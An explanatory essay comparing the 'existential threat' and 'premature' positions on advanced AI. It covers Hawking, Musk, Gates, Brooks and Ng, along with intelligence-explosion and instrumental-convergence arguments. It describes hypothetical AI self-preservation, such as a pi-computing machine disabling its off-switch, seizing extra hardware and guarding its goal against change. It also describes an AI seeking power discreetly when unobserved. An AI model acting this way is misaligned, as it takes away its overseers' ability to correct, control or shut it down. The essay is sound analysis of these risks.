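# Is advanced AI an existential threat, or is the fear premature? The assumptions on each side

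## The two positions and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as recognizing a face or answering a question. In 2014 and 2015, an old worry that a sufficiently advanced AI could escape human control and end the human race reached a wide public. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the technology founders Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced it. Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng, who built AI systems for a living, replied that the worry was premature.

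Hawking, Musk and Gates took the concerned position that advanced AI may threaten human survival and that work on the danger should not wait. Brooks and Ng took the "premature" position that the danger is too remote, unlikely or ill-defined to deserve serious effort now. More than a decade later, people still defend both positions, though AI systems have changed a great deal.

### The five people

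Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge who showed that black holes have a temperature and give off radiation. His *A Brief History of Time* spent 237 weeks on the Sunday Times best-seller list, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942 - 2018*. His fame helps explain why a passing remark he made about AI made headlines.

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave his warning at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium in October 2014, as Kedmey reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). Bill Gates, a personal computer pioneer who co-founded Microsoft, gave his view in January 2015 in answer to a reader's question on the website Reddit.

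Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and its successor from 1997 to 2007. MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks* also lists him as a founder of the robot companies iRobot and Rethink Robotics. Andrew Ng works on machine learning, the part of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. He was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, and was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu at the time of the dispute.

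Brooks attributed the alarm to this difference in background. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he said it came from prominent people "who are in tech but not AI". That fits Hawking, Musk and Gates well enough, but not Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook. Russell signed a warning with Hawking in 2014, so the split was not simply between insiders and outsiders.

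### What the danger is, and from what kind of AI

An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The second part includes futures where people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. Mass unemployment or a wave of AI-assisted fraud could be very bad, but neither counts as existential because a society can recover from them.

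Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it cannot draft a letter or plan a holiday. Demis Hassabis, head of the laboratory Google DeepMind, has described AGI in much the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI. It requires an AI system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, applies the kinds of cognitive tests used on people, and combines the results into a score on which 100 percent means AGI.

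*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions of this type, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way and that a list of mental tasks leaves out physical ones such as walking. It favors definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The choice of definition affects forecasts. Two people who both expect "human-level AI" in thirty years may have different machines in mind, and someone whose definition requires manual skill as well as mental ability will probably name a later date.

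Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. AGI could lead to it through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Stephen Hawking described such a loop in an interview for the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014). He said that full artificial intelligence would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate", and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

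### How present-day AI works

Nearly all leading AI systems now run on neural networks. A neural network is made up of layers of many simple processing units, or nodes, which loosely resemble the neurons of a brain. Each node receives numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), combines the results into a new number and passes it on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that processes images. Its first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects.

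Training is the process that sets the weights. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. This is repeated over an enormous number of examples. No programmer decides the value of any single weight. The first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage refines the model. Developers may, for instance, reward the outputs that people prefer and penalize the rest.

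A large language model is a neural network that developers have trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarize. Its basic training task is to predict which piece of text comes next. Hawking's speech equipment did a simpler version of this in 2014, using software from the British company SwiftKey that was already in use as a smartphone keyboard. The software learned his habits of phrasing and suggested the word he might want next.

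An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little supervision, and acts through tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A language model alone only returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, act and receive the results of its actions. Bengio and colleagues list Claude Code, which writes and edits computer programs, as one example. The distinction matters when discussing danger because a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone has looked.

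### Alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. This is difficult partly because developers have no dependable way to write an aim directly into a network's weights. Instead, they train the network by rewarding some behavior and penalizing other behavior, then test whether the resulting system pursues the intended aims.

This can fail in at least two ways, which Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. In goal misspecification, the developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. If they reward answers that people like, for example, they may get flattery instead of accuracy. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is sound, but the system learns a different goal that happens to match the intended one during training. For example, a robot trained to leave buildings where the exit is always on the right may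 learn to find exits, or it may learn only to turn right. Its developers will not discover which until they put it in a building with the exit on the left.

Neither failure involves ill will by the machine. Much of the concerned position rests on the argument from instrumental goals, which doesn't assume ill will either. An instrumental goal is an aim, such as staying switched on, that helps with almost any other aim. A capable system with a slightly wrong objective might therefore resist being shut down simply because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

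Here the two sides were partly discussing different dangers. Brooks wrote of "malevolent AI" and Ng spoke of AI "turning evil", and both found the prospect far-fetched. Hawking, in his remarks to the BBC, feared that people would be outcompeted and did not mention malice. Even a good argument that machines will not come to hate us does not address his fear.

### What AI could do in 2014

Both sides were looking at the same machines. In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), Hawking, two other physicists and Russell listed the landmarks of the day: self-driving cars, IBM's Watson winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana.

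Brooks described what existing systems could do. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, could by then tell whether an image showed a cat, or warn from temperature readings that something inside a jet engine was about to fail. The Roomba, his old company's floor-cleaning robot, found its way around rearranged furniture and circled over a patch of floor until the sound of dirt in its suction system died down, but it did not distinguish people from other obstacles. Baxter, Rethink's factory robot, repeated tasks people had trained it to do and stopped when it bumped into someone. Brooks added that nobody was seriously trying to combine Watson's store of knowledge with a robot's body, because the technical difficulties were enormous and poorly understood.

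Other statements from the period are similar. According to Design News (2015), Gates predicted that computer vision, speech understanding and translation would be "very good" within ten years, and that robots would learn to pick fruit and move hospital patients. Machines could not yet do these things well. Ng, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, called the AI of the day "still very limited" and said that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people give the network examples and the right answer for each.

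The two sides largely agreed on the facts. Hawking and his co-authors read the landmarks as early signs of a much larger change. Brooks considered them real advances in one part of intelligence, but saw no reason to expect the other parts to follow from them.

According to Bengio and colleagues, by February 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. By December 2026, the best agents' time horizon on software work had passed a full working day.

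### Growth, control and timing

The two sides disagree largely because they make different assumptions, mainly of three kinds. A growth assumption is about how far and how fast AI abilities will rise. A control assumption is about whether people can keep capable AI doing what they intend. A timing assumption is about when work on the danger becomes useful.

| Position | Growth | Control | Timing |
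|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | AI can pass human ability, perhaps within decades and perhaps abruptly | People may be unable to keep such AI doing what they intend | Work has to begin before dangerous systems exist |
| "Premature" | Human-level AI is very far off, probably centuries, and needs discoveries nobody has made | AI remains a tool, with no aims of its own that could turn against people | Work now is wasted, since nobody knows what a dangerous system would look like |

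The timing assumption depends on the other two. If dangerous AI will arrive in D years and people need W years to learn how to control it, work has to start within D − W years. Nobody knows either quantity, but with W at 40, for example, work could wait 10 years if D is 50 and 260 years if D is 300. A person can therefore conclude that work should start now because they expect D to be short or W to be long, and two people who agree on when AGI will arrive may still disagree about what to do this year.

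The concerned side also wants to start early because there may be no chance to learn from a failure. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and another of Hawking's co-authors, gave Scientific American the example of fire, which people got wrong a number of times before they invented the fire extinguisher. With human-level AI, he said, "we want to get things right the first time." In reply, Ng questions the subtraction's premise that a year of work done today counts toward W. If the dangerous machines will be nothing like present ones, early work may count for very little, and in a 2015 interview Ng said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively.

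The positions can overlap, because a person may think the danger is real but distant. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reproduces an answer in which Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, without being superintelligent, and placed the serious concern "a few decades after that". Ng did not rule the danger out either. In the interview that made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars famous, he allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years (Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*). Fortune (2016) reported that he told a San Francisco conference a year later that he had no objection to committees studying the matter, as long as he did not have to sit on one. Gates and Ng both considered the danger possible, but they differed over whether it was decades or centuries away and whether that distance was a reason to leave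 it alone.

Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, combined the assumptions differently. He told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence would come within the next few decades, a view of growth close to Hawking's. He was much more hopeful than Hawking about control, and expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he also acknowledged that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than its makers would help them, ignore them or destroy them.

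## The 2014 warning by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Wilczek, like Tegmark, is a physicist at MIT, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for his work on the strong nuclear force. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas at the time. The four feared that people would dismiss the idea of such a machine as science fiction, and they gave their reasons for taking it seriously.

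### The argument in five premises

The article in The Independent is a short newspaper piece and does not number its steps, but the argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. No physical law stops matter from being arranged so that it computes better than a human brain.
2. AI research is moving fast, with more money behind it than ever and a maturing theory.
3. Machines with superhuman intelligence could improve their own design again and again, so the change could be explosive.
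4. In the short term the effects of AI depend on who controls it, but in the long term they depend on whether anyone can control it at all.
5. Outside four small non-profit institutes, hardly anyone is doing serious research on the problem.

The conclusion is that people should start working now to gain the benefits of AI and avoid the risks.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 are factual claims about physics and the state of the field in 2014. Premise 3 is a cautious prediction, since the authors said only that an explosive transition was possible. Premise 4 mixes the two. A technology nobody controls is plainly dangerous in a way that a badly used one is not, but whether AI will ever be such a technology is a prediction.

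Premise 1 is the least controversial. Hawking defended it in an October 2016 speech, reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He saw "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can, and inferred that computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. The philosopher David Chalmers had already examined this step in *The Singularity* (2010). He noted that even well-known skeptics about computer intelligence, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, accept that the brain is a mechanical system of some kind, which leaves open the possibility of building another. He also thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest intelligence possible. But the premise includes no date, so someone who expects human-level AI in three hundred years can accept it.

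Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek came closer to giving a date under premise 2, where they wrote that the achievements of 2014 would probably look small beside those of the coming decades. Forecasts like this had a poor record. According to Chalmers, I. J. Good, whose work premise 3 draws on, expected a machine far beyond human ability by 2000. Chalmers took the danger seriously, yet in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

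Hawking, Russell and Tegmark had a stake in premise 5. One of the four institutes named in the warning, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), described them as its advisers, so they were in effect asking for more of the work they already advised on. That doesn't make the premise false, and Ng instead disputed the idea that more such research would help.

The conclusion depends on premises 1 and 4. If machines could never surpass humans, or if humans could always control them, there would be no existential threat to prepare for. Premise 3 is not essential. If AI surpassed human ability slowly, through a century of ordinary human research, people would still have to solve the problem of control, although they would have had longer to work on it and more chances to learn from mistakes.

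The argument also depends on the unstated assumptions that research begun decades early can be useful and that an AI nobody controlled would harm people. The article supports the first only by comparing the situation to receiving a message that aliens will arrive in a few decades. For the second, it gives examples of what such a machine might do, including outwitting financial markets and manipulating political leaders, but it doesn't explain why a machine would do these things. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had offered an explanation a few years earlier.

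### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War (Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines would be even better designers. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

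Good's definition implies that the machine can design something better than people can, but not quite that it can design something better than itself. Chalmers filled this small gap by pointing out that if people designed the machine, it is one of the things people can design, so anything better than their best work is also better than the machine. This establishes the first step of the loop, in which the machine designs a better machine.

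To keep it going, Chalmers also assumed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack.

Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was not only giving a warning. His best-known sentence describes the machine as the last invention people need ever make, but people often leave out its ending, which Bostrom includes. The claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." So even the most hopeful reading of the intelligence explosion depended on the assumption that people could control the machine.

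### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A machine that can improve its successor doesn't necessarily start an intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and that each time the software doubles in quality, they do twice as much research per month. The first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling requires more research than the one before, because the easier discoveries are made first.

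If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, systems that work twice as fast will finish it in 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. If it needs twice as much research, they will take 12 months again, and if it needs three times as much, they will take 18 months. The table continues this calculation for five doublings.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total months |
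|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 37 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 3 times | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | 158 |

The machines improve their successors in every row, but each doubling comes faster than the last only in the top row. In that row, each improvement speeds up research more than the harder remaining problems slow it down.

Economists measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and fades below 1. The three rows correspond to r values of about 1.7, 1 and 0.6.

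The best available estimates of r for AI are above 1, but they are uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average of these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

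That calculation assumes that AI already does all of the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short. The estimates are also imprecise. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. Chan and colleagues point out that the data come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from hardware, in which case r is lower than it looks. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues judge that AI had not yet sped up AI research enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. An explosion is therefore a real possibility but far from an established forecast, which is roughly how the 2014 article put it.

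Critics give more weight to diminishing returns. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among those who hold that diminishing returns, or more basic limits on self-improvement, rule out a rapid escape from human control. Chalmers considered a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed, so machines would become somewhat more intelligent without an intelligence explosion.

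Chalmers replied that the gains might just as well grow. He argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small on any wide scale of possible minds, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could not. He added that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects. The Turing example is suggestive, but it compares two people at one moment, so it is weak evidence about whether the hundredth improvement to a machine is harder to find than the tenth. The estimates of r, though flawed, are a better guide.

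The time each cycle of the loop takes could also limit how much growth speeds up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that models of the loop have neglected this time, which he calls the generation time. A new AI system has to be designed and trained before it can help build the next, and a large training run can take three months or more. If a full cycle could never take less than six months, the top row of the table would run 12, 9, 6.8, 6, 6, 6 and so on. Growth would stop accelerating but would still be very fast, since two doublings a year multiply a quantity by about a thousand in five years.

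Ord also expects progress to level off eventually, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and perhaps well before any machine reaches the highest intelligence possible. This is a good reason to distrust claims of infinite growth. It is less reassuring about the danger, because people who worry about it assume only that machines will pass human ability by a wide margin before anyone has learned to control them.

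### Competence and malice

Hawking made the same case to a much larger audience on 2 December 2014, when the BBC broadcast an interview about his new speech equipment. He praised the simple AI that people already used, but said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His wording was bolder than in May, when the newspaper article said that self-improvement could produce an explosive transition. He now said that AI "would take off on its own", as if r were certain to be above 1.

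AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films, in which machines wage war on humans. But Hawking's point about slow biological evolution did not depend on machines being hostile.

In October 2015, Hawking answered readers' questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) published the replies in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI complained of constantly having "The Terminator Conversation" with students, and suggested that the true danger was software ruthlessly pursuing a badly written function. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the argument. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own.

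Hawking illustrated this with ants. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, the ants will drown. The comparison assumes that the builder is far more powerful than the ants and doesn't consider them when making plans. An intelligence explosion is one way such a gap in power could arise, but a separate argument is needed to show that a machine might leave people out of its plans.

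In other answers, Hawking said that researchers did not agree on when human-level AI would come, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to be sure it would or would not arrive within their lifetime. He argued that learning to make it beneficial might take decades, so research should begin now and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". This is the most defensible form of the argument for concern because it rests on uncertainty about the date, and anyone confident that human-level AI is centuries away has to justify that confidence.

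### Why a clever machine need not have good goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a system's intelligence is independent of its final goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake and not as a step toward something else. Under this "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's argument opposes the common assumption that a machine far wiser than us would also be kinder, or would at least see that harming us is foolish.

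Bostrom used the word "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Making a chess program stronger, for example, improves its moves, but it still plays to win, even against a child. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, for instance, and a mind that could change itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

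One objection is that moral truths may exist, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover and act on them. Bostrom replied that his thesis could survive even if they do, because a system might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp those truths or be moved by them. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals are physically possible.

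Bostrom's thesis is about which machines could exist, and it is not enough by itself to predict which ones people will build. Developers do not pick goals at random, and they work hard to make their systems useful and agreeable. But if the thesis is right, good goals do not come automatically with high intelligence, so somebody has to build them in.

### Why a harmless goal may not be enough

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine with an odd but innocent goal might still be unsafe. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve their own abilities and guard their goals against change, and that these tendencies would be "present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed this idea into what he named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals are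 useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarked that most people have no drive to fill out their tax return, but they do it because it saves trouble with everything else they want to do. A machine would similarly try to stay switched on because being switched off would interfere with its other goals.

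One of Bostrom's own examples, a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi, shows how the reasoning goes once it has some invented numbers. Suppose the machine produces a billion digits a day and ranks its plans by how many digits each would yield in a year. Its operators intend to switch it off after 10 days because they need the computer for something else. The machine compares three plans:

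- It works until the operators switch it off. This gives 10 billion digits.
- It spends one day disabling the switch and then works for 364 days. This gives 364 billion digits.
- It spends two days disabling the switch and taking over a second, identical computer, then runs both for 363 days. This gives 726 billion digits.

A program that picks the plan with the highest total picks the last one. The total includes neither fear of death nor dislike of the operators. If the goal were to count grains of sand or sort letters, the totals would change but the plans would rank in the same order.

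The machine would also have a reason to protect its goal. If its operators wanted it to forecast the weather instead of calculating pi, it would try to prevent the change, because it ranks plans by how many digits of pi they produce and this one would produce few. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct a faulty AI after switching it on.

The operators could add a rule that subtracts a trillion digits from any plan that tampers with the switch, and the first plan would then score highest. This is the kind of counteraction Omohundro had in mind. But the operators would have to foresee every harmful shortcut, and they cannot write such a rule directly into a neural network's weights.

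A modest goal does not obviously avoid the problem either. Bostrom considered a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each count would make it very slightly more certain that there were 32. If nothing counts against using more resources, the machine has no reason to stop. A simple rule that one check is enough would fix this case, so the example does not show that safe goals are impossible, but it does show that people can fail to notice what a goal leaves out.

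Bostrom also argued that a machine's good record in the laboratory, where it has little power, is weak evidence of how it would behave with much more. The pi machine may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, but its behavior would change at once if it expected more digits from getting rid of people.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

Good's loop treats intelligence as a quantity that can keep rising, like temperature. Many researchers doubt that such a quantity exists, because people and machines have various abilities that do not rise together. Chalmers answered by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". In his version, the loop requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create programs that are even better at it. If other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rise along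 with that one, they will grow rapidly too.

This keeps the loop intact but leaves open which abilities will follow. A machine that becomes vastly better at writing software won't necessarily become better at persuading people or winning a war, as Chalmers acknowledged. He thought that a brilliant designer that lacked an ability could perhaps build another system that had it.

Ord raises a related problem. Most recent models of the loop track how efficiently AI uses computing power, so they describe growth in the supply of machine labor more than growth in intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. In fields without such checks, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. AI could then improve quickly in some fields and stay ordinary in others.

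Such an AI would be less threatening than Good's machine, which by definition outperforms people at everything. Chan and colleagues note that an early lead in only a few fields, such as mathematics and computer security, would give society more time to respond. But such an AI might still be dangerous. Success is easy to check in breaking into computer systems, and a machine that excelled at it could do great harm even if it were bad at conversation.

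### Whether trained systems have goals at all

In the Reddit session, a biologist objected that living things compete for resources because evolution selected for it, and that there was no reason to expect machines to do the same. Hawking partly agreed. In the answers that Tegmark published, he wrote that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, and that people should avoid assuming it would resemble an evolved creature. But he cited Omohundro for the view that surviving and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve whatever goal it had.

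*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) draws a stronger objection from the biologist's. Nobody was guiding evolution to produce creatures that don't seek power, but developers can try to train AI systems not to seek it, and this may not be very hard.

A more basic doubt is that a neural network trained on examples may not work like the pi machine, which was defined as a program that adds up a score for each option and picks the highest. The network may instead have learned a loose set of habits, some of them conflicting, with no single goal behind them. If so, the calculation about the switch doesn't apply to it.

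Krakovna and Kramar (2023) offer a partial reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start from the premise that training rarely singles out one goal, because many goals would have earned the same rewards. They assume that the system has learned one of these goals, place it in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove that under some simplifying assumptions it is likely to avoid shutdown. The proof is a good answer to the claim that a system that behaved well in training must have learned the right goal, but it doesn't address doubts about whether the system has learned a goal at all, because it assumes that it has.

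Developers may also make the problem worse by trying to train it away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Russell's line that a robot "can't fetch coffee" if it is dead, then considers penalizing a system whenever it seeks power. Because gaining power often helps produce the results that developers reward, a system penalized only when someone is watching might learn to seek power discreetly.

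Chalmers agreed that an AI with no goals of its own, which only answers questions, would probably be safer, at least in responsible hands, but he doubted that people would stop there. So far he has been right, since developers now sell agents that pursue tasks over many steps. But an agent can follow an instruction without having a lasting goal that it would defend against its owner, so the objection still has some force.

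Philosophers disagree about how much the instrumental argument proves. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal case nor the mathematical theorems establish instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support an existential threat. Showing that staying switched on is useful to a machine falls well short of showing that the machine will take power from humanity. The pi machine, for example, might get most of its digits by being helpful enough that nobody wants to switch it off.

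Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This links the control assumption to the growth assumption. Fighting its operators is risky for an AI of modest ability, which does better by cooperating, but the risk is smaller for an AI far beyond human ability. The argument from instrumental goals is therefore strongest in the case that those who call the fear premature regard as remote.

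### Hawking's Cambridge speech of 2016

Hawking returned to the subject on 19 October 2016, at the opening in Cambridge of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research center that also involved Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. He repeated much of the 2014 article and spoke of the disease and poverty that AI might help to end. But he also said that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. Taken alone, that phrase suggests a rebellious machine, an idea he had rejected a year earlier. He still held his earlier view, and his last book, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), contains both the phrase and his analogy about ants.

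In the speech, Hawking predicted that powerful AI would be either humanity's greatest blessing or its greatest disaster, and added, "We do not yet know which." A skeptic can fairly object that most technologies turn out to be neither. A defender can reply that Hawking meant machines able to outdo people at everything, and that a middling outcome is harder to imagine once people are no longer the most capable beings on the planet. That reply depends on the prediction that such machines will come.

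In the speech, Hawking recalled that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and said he was glad someone had been listening. They had complained then that almost nobody outside a few non-profit institutes was working on the problem, which was already a little less true by the time of the speech.

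## What Musk and Gates warned of, and what they did afterwards

Elon Musk was responsible for part of that change. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million for research grants to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded. By the end of the year he had also helped to found OpenAI, a laboratory that aimed to build AGI. Musk has both warned about AI and built it ever since, and critics take this as a sign that he doesn't mean the warnings. Gates has never run an AI laboratory, but Microsoft, which he co-founded, became a major backer of OpenAI, so a milder form of the same suspicion applies to him.

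### Musk's demon

Musk took questions at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aerospace department on 24 October 2014, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* reports that someone asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. He answered that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. He was "increasingly inclined" to want some oversight by regulators, nationally and perhaps internationally, so that people did not do "something very foolish".

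Musk then compared AI developers to the man in a story who draws a pentagram, brings holy water and is sure he can control the demon he summons. He added that it "doesn't work out", according to the transcript CSER published.

The answer contains a control assumption, that builders overrate their power over what they build, and a timing assumption, that the rules have to be in place before the first accident. Musk gave no date, but he did suggest how far AI might go. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quotes him as saying that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible.

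Some of this probably came from Bostrom. On 3 August 2014 Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message, he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (quoted in Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer, hands over to the operating system and then has nothing left to do. The demon story also fits Bostrom's distrust of a machine's good behaviour in the laboratory.

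But Bostrom's book had only come out that summer. By October, Musk had been on CSER's advisory board for several months and had invested in Vicarious, an AI start-up, which he said he did to keep an eye on the risks. The book may have strengthened a worry he already had.

The story is weak as an argument. Demons want to do harm, so the comparison implies malice, which Hawking later told people to set aside, and a skeptic could fairly answer that nobody was building anything malicious. Musk's point doesn't depend on malice, though, because it is about the man's overconfidence. Musk said something similar about the *Terminator* films, whose engineers did not expect the outcome they got. The claim that people overestimate their control over what they build fits the history of engineering accidents, but in 2014 nobody could test it on an AI system powerful enough to be hard to control.

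Musk also didn't say what a regulator should inspect or forbid when he called for oversight, and at the time it would have been hard to say. A defender could reply that a regulator can start by only gathering information about what laboratories are building. It wouldn't need a theory of what a dangerous system looks like to do that, and it would already exist when somebody had such a theory.

### Gates's answer in stages

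Three months later, in an answer on Reddit that Quartz printed, Gates wrote that machines would first take over many jobs and become dangerous a few decades after that. He placed himself "in the camp that is concerned", but expected the first stage to be good for people "if we manage it well". He wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

In an interview the week before, Gates had said that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* summarizes the two worries he raised there: that people would lose jobs that give them a sense of purpose, and that strong AI might end up "conflicting with the goals of human systems". The second worry amounts to the control assumption.

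Gates therefore shared Musk's fear about control but expected the danger to arrive slowly. Even if they had agreed on the timing, they would still have disagreed about the response, since Musk wanted regulators and Gates mainly wanted people to pay attention.

The stages are reassuring because machines would take over many jobs decades before they became dangerous, which would give everyone a long warning. This holds only if the abilities arrive in that order and that far apart.

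### Musk from OpenAI to xAI

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Musk has said he wanted a counterweight to Google, which then led the field. He left OpenAI's board in 2018.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit, and wanted governments to impose the pause if laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. In the same month, Musk registered a new company, xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

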